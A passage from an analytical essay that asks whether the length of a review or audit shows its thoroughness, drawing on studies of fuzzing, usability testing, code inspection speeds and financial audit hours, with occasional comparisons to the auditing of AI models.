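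The pattern is not perfectly regular. On one program, libxml2, coverage unexpectedly sped up partway through, and even a three-month run showed two phases of growth. But other work also supports the pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and colleagues in which code coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount of coverage.

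The resources needed to find new bugs are a reason to doubt that faster machines alone could make up for OpenAI's shorter testing windows. A better search method can help more. Böhme and Falk quote security researcher Cornelius Aschermann as saying that improved fuzzing tools can reduce the resources needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude.

Using one average rate for all faults hides the increase in the time needed to find each new one. In the example with 30 faults, the average rate is 0.037 per hour. With that rate, the formula predicts that a reviewer will find 77 per cent of the faults in 40 hours, but the correct figure is 45 per cent. The average is misleading because it includes all the times the reviewer would run into the same easy faults again.

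*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) does use an average. Nielsen and Landauer looked at 11 studies in which people searched for features that made software hard to use, and they measured effort by the number of people instead of hours. Their curves fit the data well, but the data include only problems that somebody found. In a test of an office program with 15 users, 76 of the 145 problems found came up with only one user each, so there were probably many more that none of them encountered.

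Problems that are hard to find can still be serious. Nielsen and Landauer cite earlier research in which expert inspectors were only slightly more likely to find severe problems than minor ones, although the difference was much larger in tests with users.

### What a short review should do to a reader's confidence

Readers of an audit report usually have to work backward from roughly how long the review took to whether it was adequate. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a belief in light of evidence, to work out how much the review's length should change their view.

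Suppose a reader starts out 70 per cent confident that a review was adequate. Suppose also that 5 per cent of adequate reviews are short, compared with 40 per cent of inadequate ones. These figures are invented, but they make the reasoning easy to follow. Out of 1,000 such reviews:

| | Short | Normal length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Inadequate | 120 | 180 | 300 |
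| All reviews | 155 | 845 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 155 short reviews are adequate, so learning that a review was short should lower the reader's confidence in it from 70 to 23 per cent, a drop of 47 percentage points. Of the 845 reviews of normal length, 665 are adequate, so learning that a review was of normal length should raise confidence by only nine points, to 79 per cent.

A normal review length is only weak evidence that a review was adequate, because 180 of the 300 inadequate reviews also took a normal amount of time. If 90 per cent of inadequate reviews were short, a normal length would raise the reader's confidence to 96 per cent. So anyone who wants to use length as reassurance needs a reason to think that bad reviewers nearly always finish early. Bad reviewers seem unlikely to do so if they have a fixed testing window and the client expects them to use all of it.

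Review time becomes a less useful signal if reviewers know that readers check it. Suppose half of the 120 reviewers who did quick, inadequate reviews pad their time until it looks normal, without making their reviews adequate. A short review is now 37 per cent likely to be adequate, and a normal one 73 per cent. If the padding continues until only 5 per cent of inadequate reviews are short, the same share as among adequate ones, both figures are 70 per cent. That is the same probability the reader would assign without knowing the review's length.

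### Why equal hours find different amounts

Even if everyone reported review length honestly, it would be hard to interpret because r varies so much between reviews. In Nielsen and Landauer's studies, each new person found an average of 31 per cent of the usability problems that earlier people had missed, but the figure ranged from 12 per cent in one study to 58 per cent in another. By their formula, five people would find 84 per cent of the problems at the average rate and 47 per cent at the lowest.

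Skill accounts for some of this. In one of the studies, three groups inspected the same telephone banking system. A typical non-specialist found 22 per cent of the known problems, a usability specialist 41 per cent, and a usability specialist who also knew that kind of system 60 per cent. It would take nearly four non-specialists to find as many problems as one person from the last group, so a reader who saw only the hours would rate the non-specialists as more thorough.

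McQueen and colleagues assume an even larger gap between novice and expert attackers. One of their experts judged that a novice could exploit three of 20 known software flaws and an expert all 20. By their formula, a novice who has to wait for a new flaw to turn up needs about 193 days on average to break in, and an expert needs 21. The gap rests on one person's judgement of 20 flaws, so it is only a rough guide.

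The banking study also shows that familiarity helps, since the best group differed from ordinary specialists in knowing the kind of system they were inspecting. Reviewers who have tested a developer's previous model may likewise skip most of the learning phase. They could do a better job than newcomers in half the time, but they may also be more inclined to look where they found faults last time.

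Tools and working methods have a similar effect. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* reports a correlation of 0.76 between how well testers carried out a test and how many problems they found. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* finds evidence that teams hunting for security bugs do better when they look briefly at many targets before studying any of them in depth. As good methods spread, more of the short reviews will be adequate. If 20 per cent of adequate reviews in the earlier example were short, instead of 5 per cent, a reader who saw a short review could be 54 per cent confident that it was adequate, instead of 23 per cent.

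Difficult material can make a review both longer and less thorough. Nielsen and Landauer note that problems are probably easier to find in a rough first design than in one that has been through many revisions. Nielsen also found that inspectors were much worse at noticing missing features in a paper mock-up than in a working prototype. A reviewer may therefore spend three weeks on a polished system and find half of what a colleague finds in three days on a crude one. The difficulty of the search can't be judged from the hours alone, but planting known faults in the system is one way to measure it.

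Sometimes the findings determine the length of the review. Imagine a company that gives every audit team one week, plus two more if it finds something serious. All of the company's long audits will contain serious findings and none of its short ones will, even if nobody finds anything in the extra two weeks. An outsider comparing the reports would conclude that longer audits catch more. At a company that ends testing as soon as a model fails, the shortest audits would have the worst findings. The length of the investigation at OpenAI likewise partly reflects how incomplete the evidence was at the start.

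## Do software inspectors who read more slowly find more defects?

Since at least the 1970s, software engineers have measured how fast people review code. On average, people who read more slowly seem to find a larger share of the defects. But finding defects also slows people down, and most studies can't fully separate the two effects.

### Formal inspection

Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), set out a method that IBM had been using for about three years. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, leads a team of about four people. The others are usually the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code and a tester. They go through the code in up to five steps:

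| Step | What happens | Pace for code |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | The designer explains the program | usually unnecessary by this stage |
| Preparation | Each person studies the code alone | 125 lines an hour |
| Inspection | One person paraphrases the code aloud while the team looks for errors | 150 lines an hour |
| Rework | The programmer fixes the errors | 16 hours per 1,000 lines |
| Follow-up | The moderator checks the fixes | no set pace |

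At this pace, each person needs eight hours to prepare 1,000 lines and another six hours and 40 minutes to inspect them with the team. For four people that comes to about 59 person-hours before anyone fixes anything. Fagan also advised teams to stop after two hours, because after that they became worse at finding errors and needed time on something else to recover. A team that held two sessions a day would inspect about 600 lines.

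Fagan presented these rates as conservative figures for scheduling, and expected organisations to replace them with figures from their own projects. He didn't claim that people find the most errors at 150 lines an hour.

There was still a good reason to keep the speed steady. Fagan wanted managers to run programming like an industrial process, with measurements at every stage, and the main measurement was the number of errors each inspection found. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the errors inspections usually find. If they usually find half and a team has found ten errors in one part of a program, about ten probably remain. Managers can then compare the parts and inspect the worst again. But the comparison is unreliable if one team spent two days on its code and another spent an afternoon, because the second team might have found fewer errors only because it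 rushed.

In a 1975 case from Fagan's own article, the insurance company Aetna inspected a business program of 4,439 lines. Its reviewers prepared for the code inspection at 709 lines an hour and inspected the code at 539, roughly four to six times the rates in the table. They also went through the design quickly. The design and code inspections together still found 82 per cent of the errors that were ever found, or 38 of 46 per 1,000 lines. The programmers' own tests caught the rest, and no more turned up in the acceptance test or the first six months of use.

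This is only one program, and some errors may have gone unnoticed in those six months. Still, a pace that would have looked careless for an operating system seems to have been fine for an insurer's business software. The right pace for auditing AI transcripts probably also depends on the material, which ranges from short chats to logs as long as those from the Hugging Face attack.

### Developers who review their own code

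Fagan's figures don't show whether slower reading helps, because he didn't compare fast and slow reviews of similar code. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) came much closer to that comparison in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. They used two sets of records, covering 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers log their time and defects and review their own designs and code.

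Kemerer and Paulk found that review rate had a significant effect on defect removal effectiveness, the share of the defects present that a review removes, even after they controlled for developer ability and other features of the work. They needed to control for ability because good programmers might also review more slowly. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

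This is fairly good evidence that pace itself matters, but it isn't conclusive, because the developers chose their own speed. Someone who was tired or bored with an exercise might have read quickly and also paid less attention, and controlling for general ability wouldn't remove that effect.

Two hundred lines an hour has since become a common rule of thumb, but keeping to it is weak evidence of thoroughness. If a careful code review catches 55 or 60 per cent of the defects, a review known only to have kept to the recommended speed should be expected to miss 40 or 45 per cent. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also draws on data from these courses, reports that design reviews caught 53 per cent of the defects developers had introduced during design. That figure apparently includes reviews at all speeds, so keeping to the recommended pace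 may have raised the share from about half to about two-thirds, although the two analyses may not have counted defects in the same way.

These developers were also checking their own work. They already knew what each part of the program was for, so they didn't have to spend time learning it, but a programmer who misunderstood the task while writing the code may well misunderstand it again while reading it. An outside auditor is less likely to repeat that mistake but has to learn the program first, so 200 lines an hour could be too fast for an auditor even if it suits the program's author.

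Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, an earlier study of the same kind of data, found that programmers' ability had a significant effect on the quality of their software, but that years of experience did not. The long careers listed in a report may therefore be weaker evidence of its reviewers' skill than they appear. Paulk also found that people could carry out reviews consistently and still read faster than the recommended rate, so a statement that every change "went through review" doesn't show how fast the reviewers read.

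If an AI agent writes 10,000 lines of code overnight, one person reading at the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour would need 50 hours to review them. Even that might not be enough if the AI's errors are mostly in code that looks tidy and plausible. People wrote the programs that Kemerer and Paulk studied, and AI may make different mistakes.

### The speed limits from Cisco

The best-known speed limits for code review come from SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. In 2006 it finished a ten-month study of 50 developers at Cisco who worked on MeetingPlace, a teleconferencing product. The developers used SmartBear's tool, which recorded each review's size and the time spent on it. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code.

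SmartBear's summary on CM Crossroads, a website for software developers, recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time, never more than 400, and going no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. The average review at Cisco covered 1,280 lines, so its developers must often have exceeded the size limit, although a few very large reviews may account for much of that average.

The advice on speed relies on a chart of reading speed against defect density, meaning the number of defects that reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Density falls as speed rises, and SmartBear concludes that fast readers are less effective. But lines of code appear on both axes. Speed is lines divided by hours, and density is defects divided by lines, so:

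defects found per 1,000 lines = 1,000 × defects found per hour ÷ lines read per hour

SmartBear tells reviewers to expect about 15 defects an hour. Suppose a reviewer finds exactly that many at every speed:

| Lines read per hour | Time to read 1,000 lines | Defects found per hour | Defects found per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 15 | 100 |
| 500 | 2 hours | 15 | 30 |
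| 1,000 | 1 hour | 15 | 15 |

The last column falls steeply even though the reviewer is equally productive every hour. It also falls smoothly, so the arithmetic gives no natural limit at 400 or 500 lines an hour.

*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley's blog post about the full study, reports that SmartBear described the number of defects found per hour as constant. The evidence is weaker than that description suggests. SmartBear didn't trust the defect records in its database, so it recounted defects from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. The rate was under 20 defects an hour in 94 per cent of these reviews, but 61 per cent found no defects. The figures show a rough ceiling on how fast people found defects, and the typical review was well below 15 an hour.

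If reviewers found a steady 15 defects an hour, the number they missed would depend on how many the code contained. Suppose first that every 1,000 lines contain 100 defects. A reviewer who reads 150 lines an hour finds all of them, one who reads 500 misses 70, and one who reads 1,000 misses 85. In that case the curve would be a fair warning, because faster reviewers would miss more defects per line.

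In ten hours, however, each of the three would find 150 defects. The slowest would have cleared 1,500 lines, and the fastest would have found the easiest defects in 10,000. Which is better depends on whether anyone else will review the other 8,500 lines. If nobody will, a quick pass over everything may be the more sensible use of ten hours, particularly when the worst defects are also easy to see.

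Reviewers also can't keep finding defects at a steady rate once there are none left. SmartBear's summary gives 50 or more defects per 1,000 lines for new code and perhaps 20 to 30 for mature code. At 15 defects an hour, a reviewer would find all 50 in 1,000 lines of new code in three hours and 20 minutes. That is 300 lines an hour, and reading more slowly would find nothing more. For code with 25 defects per 1,000 lines, the equivalent speed is 600 lines an hour. Real reviewers start finding defects more slowly well before they reach the last one, because of the diminishing returns that also affect testing. But the example shows why one speed limit can't suit both new and mature code.

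The curve could also appear even if fast readers missed no more defects than slow readers. Suppose a reviewer always reads 600 lines an hour and takes five minutes to write up each defect. A 200-line change with no defects takes 20 minutes, so the recorded speed is 600 lines an hour. A 200-line change with four defects takes 40 minutes, and the recorded speed drops to 300. The slower review appears far more effective on the chart, although the reviewer read both changes in the same way and missed no defects in either.

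Another of SmartBear's figures suggests that fast reviews found less, but the difference is much smaller than the figure implies on its own. Conley reports that 87 per cent of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour had a below-average defect density. Roughly 68 per cent of all reviews must also have been below the average, which was 32 defects per 1,000 lines, because 61 per cent found nothing and SmartBear describes the densities of the rest as evenly spread between 10 and 130.

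SmartBear also recommends spending no more than an hour on a review, but one of its two arguments for this is mistaken. According to the summary, the one-hour limit follows from two others, that nobody should read more than 400 lines at once or faster than 400 lines an hour. But reading 400 lines at or below that speed takes at least an hour. The other argument, that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes, is more plausible and is similar to Fagan's experience with two-hour meetings.

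In about 15 per cent of the study's reviews, the code's author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and these reviewers found hardly any defects. Authors may have noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or reviewers may have just checked that the code matched the notes and stopped thinking for themselves. SmartBear read a sample of 300 such reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes or asked about other parts of the code. Conley found the second more convincing and wanted to know how often reviewers had caught a defect in a line with a note. A clean AI audit report is hard to interpret for the same reason when the developer has briefed the auditors in detail on the model's safeguards.

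### The experiment at Lucent

A randomised experiment can avoid some of these problems. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports one run at Lucent Technologies while its developers were building a compiler for telephone-switching software. Over 18 months, the researchers randomly assigned each of 88 inspections to one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. When there were two teams, the programmer sometimes had to fix the defects found by the first team before the second team started.

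The experiment didn't vary reading speed. The researchers kept the developers' customary limit of about 300 lines in at most two hours of preparation. But the experiment does show what happened when an inspection used more people or took more days.

Inspections with four reviewers took more person-hours than those with two but found no more defects. Inspections with a single reviewer did worse than either. Splitting a team of four into two pairs made no difference.

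Surprisingly, teams of four found no more defects than teams of two. Duplicate findings don't explain this, because reviewers' lists hardly overlapped. The larger teams seem to have lost their advantage later, when they met to decide which of the reported issues were real. They threw out a larger share of the issues than teams of two did, and Porter and colleagues suspect that some of those were real defects, which would mean that part of the extra searching never made it into the report.

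Counting the issues each reviewer raised wouldn't have shown who was thorough either. Only 13 per cent of the issues they wrote down during preparation were defects that affected how the program worked. Most of the rest concerned style or ease of maintenance, or were false alarms.

Requiring repairs between two-person sessions doubled the usual wait before the last meeting, from 10 working days to 20. These longer inspections found no more defects than others from the same period, but there were only four of them, because the researchers stopped using the arrangement when the delays threatened the project's schedule. In *What Makes Inspections Work?*, a later summary of the Lucent research, Porter and Votta attribute the delay to the time it took to schedule the second inspection.

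Even ordinary inspections consisted mostly of waiting. The median time from the request to the meeting was ten and a half working days. The median effort was 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines, so a typical piece of code, at about 300 lines, took the whole team about seven person-hours of preparation and meetings. Lucent could truthfully have described such an inspection as "two weeks of review by experienced engineers", although their combined work added up to less than one person's working day.

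Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, reanalysed the same data to find what did make a difference. In 233 reports, individual reviewers had noted how long they prepared and what they found. Reviewers who prepared for longer tended to find more defects, but the correlation was only 0.26, which when squared means that preparation time could account for about 7 per cent of the variation. The correlation between the length of the meeting and the number of defects people first noticed there was 0.57, or about a third of the variation.

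Neither figure shows that time produced the defects. Finding more defects also adds to reviewers' time, because they have to write them down, and to teams' time, because they have to discuss them. Porter and colleagues therefore left both kinds of time out of their statistical model. They also point out that this complicates the advice to set a minimum review time, because some productive sessions were long only because there were many defects to record or discuss.

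Their model explained about half of the variation in how many defects an inspection found, using only the size of the code, its function within the compiler and whether either of two particular developers was among the reviewers. Porter and Votta report that the way the inspection was organised explained only 3 per cent. Size mattered partly because longer code has room for more defects. The effect of the two reviewers is more informative. All 11 regular reviewers had been trained in inspection and had worked at the organisation for at least five years, so an outsider would have struggled to pick out the two whose presence mattered most.

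Porter and Votta also describe experiments on how reviewers use their time. In one, 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers looked for defects in written software requirements. Some used no particular method, some used a checklist, and some followed a detailed procedure for finding one class of defect while their teammates looked for others. The teams with separate procedures found more defects than the other teams, and checklists were no better than having no method. Reviewers who followed a procedure were better at finding their own class of defect and no worse at noticing the rest. In a second experiment, having each reviewer go through the material alone a second time turned up more new defects than ending the inspection with a meeting.

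Better organisation can also shorten an inspection without making it worse. Lucent built a web-based system that removed the meeting and let programmers start fixing defects as soon as a reviewer reported them. According to Porter and Votta's early results, inspections took about 25 per cent fewer days, with no apparent drop in the number of defects found. An outsider who judged those inspections by their length would have mistaken the improvement for less thorough work.

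### The 200-line rule in open-source projects

Most programmers no longer hold formal inspection meetings. Instead, a developer uploads a change to a website, one or more colleagues comment on it, and the change goes into the codebase once somebody approves it. Researchers can study thousands of these reviews because the software records every upload, comment and approval, but it doesn't usually record how long anyone spent reading.

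McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, worked around this by using the time between upload and approval. They called a review hasty if that time was too short to read the change at 200 lines an hour. For example, a review was hasty if a colleague approved a 400-line change after 90 minutes, but not if the colleague left the change unread over a weekend and then approved it after a glance.

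McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge that this method misses many hasty reviews, but they are confident that the reviews it flags were rushed. They are probably right about most of them, but some lines take less work to review than others. If a programmer renames a variable in 1,000 places, a colleague can check the change properly in a few minutes.

The researchers then looked at whether parts of a program with more hasty reviews had more defects after release. They studied two releases of Qt, a framework for building applications, and one of ITK, a toolkit for analysing images. To keep the comparison fair, they included only parts in which every change had been reviewed. The share of hasty reviews was a significant predictor of defects in only one release, Qt 5.1.0. Changing the limit for a hasty review from 200 lines an hour to 100 made little difference. A lack of discussion was a more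 consistent warning sign, since parts with more changes that nobody had commented on had more defects in all three releases.

McIntosh and colleagues also report that in Qt 5.1.0, their model predicted a defect once the share of hasty reviews reached 10 per cent. They rounded every positive prediction up to the next whole number, so a prediction of 0.1 defects would count as one. The 10 per cent mark is therefore only the point at which the predicted number rose above zero, and does not necessarily mean a very low tolerance for haste.

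The link between haste and defects weakened when other researchers checked it. In a 2016 extension of the study, McIntosh and colleagues had found rushed reviews to be one of the strongest predictors of defects in Qt 5.1. They had left the measure out of their model for Qt 5.0 because it was too closely correlated with others. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) built their own models from the same data in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* and found that rushed reviews did not significantly predict defects in either release.

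They also applied the method to six releases of Google's Chrome browser, where every change must be reviewed. Rushed reviews were significant in only three of the six. The length of the review window, adjusted for the size of the change, wasn't significant in any of them or in their models of the two Qt releases. Removing every measure of review, including the amount of discussion and the reviewers' expertise, reduced the share of variation the models explained by at most two percentage points.

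The results were unstable because many of the measures rise and fall together. A busy part of a program has more changes, more authors, more reviews and more past defects, so a small decision about which measures to keep can change which one appears to predict defects. Krutauz and colleagues therefore turned to a Bayesian network, which maps how the measures depend on one another. In the combined data, past defects, the size of the code and the number of people who had made only minor contributions to it were directly linked to later defects. The review measures had only indirect links.

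The time between upload and approval is a very rough guide to how long anyone spent reading, and colleagues now also use code review to share knowledge and discuss designs, which takes time without necessarily uncovering defects. These studies therefore don't show that careful reading is useless. They are better evidence about the kind of timing data outsiders can usually get. Even with records of thousands of reviews and the size of every change, the length of the review window didn't help predict where defects would appear.

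A simple comparison of review counts and defects could be badly misleading. In Chrome version 39, parts of the program with fewer than ten reviews had an 18 per cent chance of a defect after release, while parts with 36 or more had a 70 per cent chance. Developers were changing the heavily reviewed parts more often, which created more chances for mistakes and more changes to review, so the reviews almost certainly didn't cause the defects. An AI company might likewise give its riskiest model the longest review, and that model could still cause the most trouble after release.

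## Do longer financial audits catch more?

In a few countries, researchers can find out how many hours auditors spent on each company's accounts, so they don't have to guess effort from the dates on a report. On average, longer audits seem to leave profits less overstated. But the effect is modest and hard to isolate, because auditors also spend longer on companies whose accounts look unreliable.

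### How researchers judge an audit

A financial audit checks whether a company's accounts follow the accounting rules and are free of serious errors. Auditors test samples of transactions and question the estimates behind the figures. The company usually corrects any mistakes they find before publishing, so the published accounts don't show what the auditors caught. Audit researchers therefore mostly have to study the errors that remain, while researchers who study software inspections can count the defects that reviewers found.

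Many of these studies look at accruals, which are the difference between a company's earnings and the cash its operations brought in. If a shop sells a sofa in December and the customer pays in February, the sale adds to December's earnings but not to its cash. Accruals are a normal part of accounting, but they depend on estimates, such as how many customers will eventually pay. A manager who wants to report a higher profit can choose optimistic estimates. Researchers therefore predict each company's accruals from its business and call the difference between the actual and predicted accruals abnormal.

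Azzali, Mazza and colleagues (2021), in *Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Affect Audit Hours*, use a simple method to estimate abnormal accruals. They assume that short-term accruals will stay in the same proportion to sales as last year, and depreciation in the same proportion to buildings and equipment. Suppose these ratios predict accruals of €2 million for a company that began the year with €100 million in assets. If the company reports earnings of €9 million but takes in only €3 million of cash, its accruals are €6 million. The €4 million above the prediction, or 4 per cent of opening assets, is abnormal.

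Large abnormal accruals may mean that a manager exaggerated earnings, or that a large customer placed an order just before the end of the year. The measure can't separate the two. Among the Italian companies that Azzali and colleagues studied, abnormal accruals averaged 18 per cent of assets in absolute value. Azzali and colleagues treat an error of 0.5 per cent of assets as large enough to matter. The average company is very unlikely to have misstated its accounts by 36 times that amount, so much of what the measure picks up must be ordinary business.

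Researchers also look for profits just above zero, because a manager whose company has narrowly made a loss has an obvious reason to adjust the figures to show a profit. A single tiny profit doesn't show that a company did this, but if far more companies report tiny profits than tiny losses, some of them probably did.

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are much better evidence that an audit missed something. But they are rarer, and they include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. In *Auditors' Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*, Heo, Kwon and Tan found restatements for 134 of 1,016 South Korean audits, and only 91 of those involved an error big enough to count as material.

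### Hours in Greece and Italy

*Audit effort and earnings management* (Caramanis and Lennox, 2008) analysed auditors' hours on 9,738 audits in Greece between 1994 and 2002. When auditors worked fewer hours, abnormal accruals were more often positive than negative, and the positive ones were larger. Companies were also more likely to push their earnings up to reach or pass zero.

These errors mostly overstated profits, as managers would usually prefer. If short audits simply let more mistakes through, the mistakes should understate profits about as often as they overstate them. The pattern fits the idea that auditors who put in more hours are better able to restrain optimistic managers.

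But cause could also run the other way. Auditors who distrust a company may work longer on it, which would hide some of the benefit of long audits. A manager who plans to exaggerate profits might also choose an auditor who won't look hard, so short audits and inflated profits would go together even if a few more hours would have changed nothing. Caramanis and Lennox used a statistical control for hours and earnings management influencing each other, and their results held. Such controls depend on assumptions about what else affects the hours, so the study is good evidence that effort helps, but weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

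Azzali and colleagues report that about 93 per cent of the companies in the Greek data were private. They wanted to know whether the Greek findings also held for companies listed on the Milan stock exchange. They collected audit hours by hand from the minutes of shareholder meetings, covering 700 annual audits of 183 companies. In 2005, halfway through the period, Italy required listed companies to switch from national accounting rules to International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which leave more to the judgement of managers and auditors.

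| | Italian rules, 2002–2004 | IFRS, 2005–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Average audit hours | 1,691 | 1,894 |
| Average abnormal accruals, as a share of assets | 20% | 17% |
| Estimated reduction with 12% more hours | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| Estimated reduction with twice the hours | 4 points | 1 point |

The last row extends the paper's formula to a larger change. Under the old rules, doubling the hours would have cut average abnormal accruals from about 20 per cent of assets to 16, a worthwhile improvement that would still have left most of them in place. Under IFRS, the estimated effect was small enough to be due to chance.

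Goodwill, the extra amount a company pays when it buys another business for more than its separate assets are worth, shows why additional audit hours might have become less useful. Under the Italian rules, companies spread the cost of goodwill over a fixed number of years, up to 20, which an auditor could check with simple arithmetic. Under IFRS, the company has to estimate whether the goodwill has lost value, and the auditor has to judge the company's forecasts. With another hour, an auditor will usually find any errors in arithmetic but may get no closer to settling whether a forecast is reasonable. AI evaluators also face many questions that require judgment, such as whether a model that behaved oddly in a test would do the same in ordinary use.

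The evidence for a change in 2005 is not very strong. When Azzali and colleagues analysed the two periods separately instead of in one model, they found only "very weak support" for a difference. The pattern did persist when they replaced 2005 and 2006 with 2008 and 2009, so auditors being new to the rules probably wasn't the only reason for it. The accounts don't seem to have got worse either, since abnormal accruals fell after the switch.

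### Troubled companies take longer to audit

Cho, Ki and Kwon (2017), in *The Effects of Accruals Quality on Audit Hours and Audit Fees*, studied the reverse, whether poor accounts lead to longer audits. Across 12,480 annual audits of listed South Korean companies, they measured how closely each company's accruals had matched its cash flows over five years. A poor match suggests that some of the reported earnings may never turn into cash.

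Cho and colleagues found that the tenth of companies with the worst accruals received about 7.5 per cent more audit hours than the tenth with the best, after controlling for size and other characteristics. The average audit took 899 hours, so the difference was about 67 hours, or eight to nine working days for one person. Without those controls, companies with poorer accruals had shorter audits, because they tended to be small and small companies take less time to audit.

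It is reasonable to read this as auditors responding to the accounts, since four of the five years in the measure came before the year under audit. They seem to have responded mainly to unpredictable businesses. Cho and colleagues split accruals quality into a part that came from a company's circumstances, such as volatile sales, and a part that came from its managers' choices and mistakes. By their estimates, a typical difference in the first part went with about 4 per cent more hours, and one in the second with less than 2 per cent more. Long hours are therefore a better sign of a difficult business than of managers' choices or mistakes.

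The South Korean and Greek results are compatible, because auditors can improve accounts a great deal and still leave them worse than average. Imagine two companies of the same size. One keeps tidy records, and its auditors finish in 600 hours and miss errors worth €100,000. The other keeps chaotic records, and its auditors work 900 hours and remove errors worth €2 million, but miss another €300,000. The longer audit caught far more, but someone who compared only the hours and the published accounts would conclude that the extra 300 hours had made the accounts worse.

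Researchers try to correct for this with abnormal hours, meaning the hours auditors worked minus the hours a model predicts for that kind of company. The model might use the company's size, debts, profitability and number of subsidiaries. Suppose it predicts 600 hours for a small manufacturer and 2,000 for a large one, and the auditors spend 750 and 1,600. The large company's audit took more than twice as long, but it was 20 per cent shorter than predicted, while the small company's was 25 per cent longer.

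Another approach, used in *Determinants of audit time as a proxy of audit quality*, is to divide the actual hours of Greek audits by the minimum that the supervisory council of the auditors' institute had prescribed but not yet put into force.

Either method can correct only for the factors it includes. The model that Cho and colleagues used explained about 55 per cent of the variation in hours, and the rest has many possible causes. Auditors might have been unusually careful or slow, or might have discovered in the second week that invoices were missing. A troubled client can therefore still be the reason for an abnormally long audit, and an abnormally short one might be the work of a careless team or a well-organised one.

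### Why fees are a poor substitute for hours

Most countries don't have public data on audit hours. In the United States, audit firms treat the hours they spend on each client as proprietary, according to *Abnormal Audit Fees and Audit Quality* (Park, Behrend and colleagues, 2020). Much of the research comes from South Korea because companies there have had to disclose both audit hours and fees since 2003.

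Researchers often use the audit fee as a measure of effort, but the fee also depends on the hourly rate, the client's bargaining power and the auditor's risk of being sued. Cho and colleagues found that South Korean auditors worked about 4 per cent longer on first-year audits, presumably because they had to learn the client's business, but charged less, probably to win the work. Anyone who judged effort by the fee would have thought these audits were less thorough than usual.

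Fees can also rise whether or not auditors work more hours. In Italy, fees and hours went up after the switch to IFRS, and Azzali and colleagues found no sign that the hourly rate had changed. But *Mandatory Corporate Governance Rules and Auditor Behavior* reports that when Greece introduced new governance rules, fees rose without an increase in hours.

Differences in audit hours may explain some contradictory findings about expensive audits. Lee and Choi, in *Abnormal audit fees and accounting quality*, found that unusually high fees went with poorer accounts among listed South Korean companies, but the link disappeared once they allowed for audit hours. The higher fees may reflect the extra time needed to audit messy accounts, rather than payment for overlooking problems.

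Unusually low fees are a more worrying sign. Park and colleagues found that companies paying such fees had larger abnormal accruals and more often met or beat analysts' profit forecasts, whether their auditors worked many hours or few. They suspect that audit firms under pressure to charge less send cheaper, less experienced staff, but they couldn't confirm this because the disclosures they used didn't break down hours by rank.

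### When regulators shorten the deadline

Hours measure effort, but auditors also need enough calendar time between the end of a company's financial year and the date its report is due. Pietsch and Messier (2017) distinguish the pressure of a tight hours budget from that of a tight deadline, and cite earlier researchers who think the deadline may be the greater threat to quality.

A change in American rules helps to separate them. In 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring many companies to publish their annual reports sooner. *Acceleration of Periodic Report Filing Dates* applied to established companies with a public float, the value of shares held by investors unaffiliated with the company, of at least $75 million. The SEC first planned to shorten the deadline for all of them to 60 days in stages. According to Posner's summary for the law firm Cooley,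 it later dropped the last stage for companies with a float below $700 million.

| Public float | Original deadline | After the first cut | From December 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 million or more | 90 days | 75 days | 60 days |
| $75 million to $700 million | 90 days | 75 days | 75 days |
| Under $75 million | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

The SEC's deadline cuts are a natural experiment, because the SEC, not the auditors, decided which companies faced a shorter deadline. *Audit time pressure and earnings quality* (Lambert, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that the quality of reported earnings fell after the cuts, but only where the time between the year-end and the audit report actually became shorter. This is what we would expect if the lost time caused the decline, because a 75-day limit makes no difference to auditors who already finish in 50 days. The decline was larger among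 the smaller companies, and it was larger after the first cut than after the second.

*Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality* examines when misstatements began rather than when companies corrected them. After the filing deadline fell from 90 to 75 days, the smaller companies subject to the rule became more likely to introduce a new misstatement. The largest companies did not, even when their deadline fell to 60 days. Losing 15 days therefore seems to have harmed reporting at some companies but not others, which makes any single minimum number of days hard to defend. Misstatements at the smaller companies became less common again after new rules required companies to test their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors in the accounts.

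*Decision Usefulness and Accelerated Filing Deadlines* (Doyle and Magilke, 2013) reports that the stock market reacted less to smaller companies' annual reports after the first cut to filing deadlines. Investors may have found the reports less useful, but a weaker reaction doesn't show that they contained more errors.

The rules on internal controls added to auditors' work at around the same time as the deadlines were shortened, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of having less time. *Unexpected Consequences* also finds that the strain on auditors affected companies the new deadlines didn't cover, because audit firms had to decide where to send their staff. Those companies are the obvious comparison group, so if their audits suffered as well, the comparison would understate the damage from the shorter deadlines.

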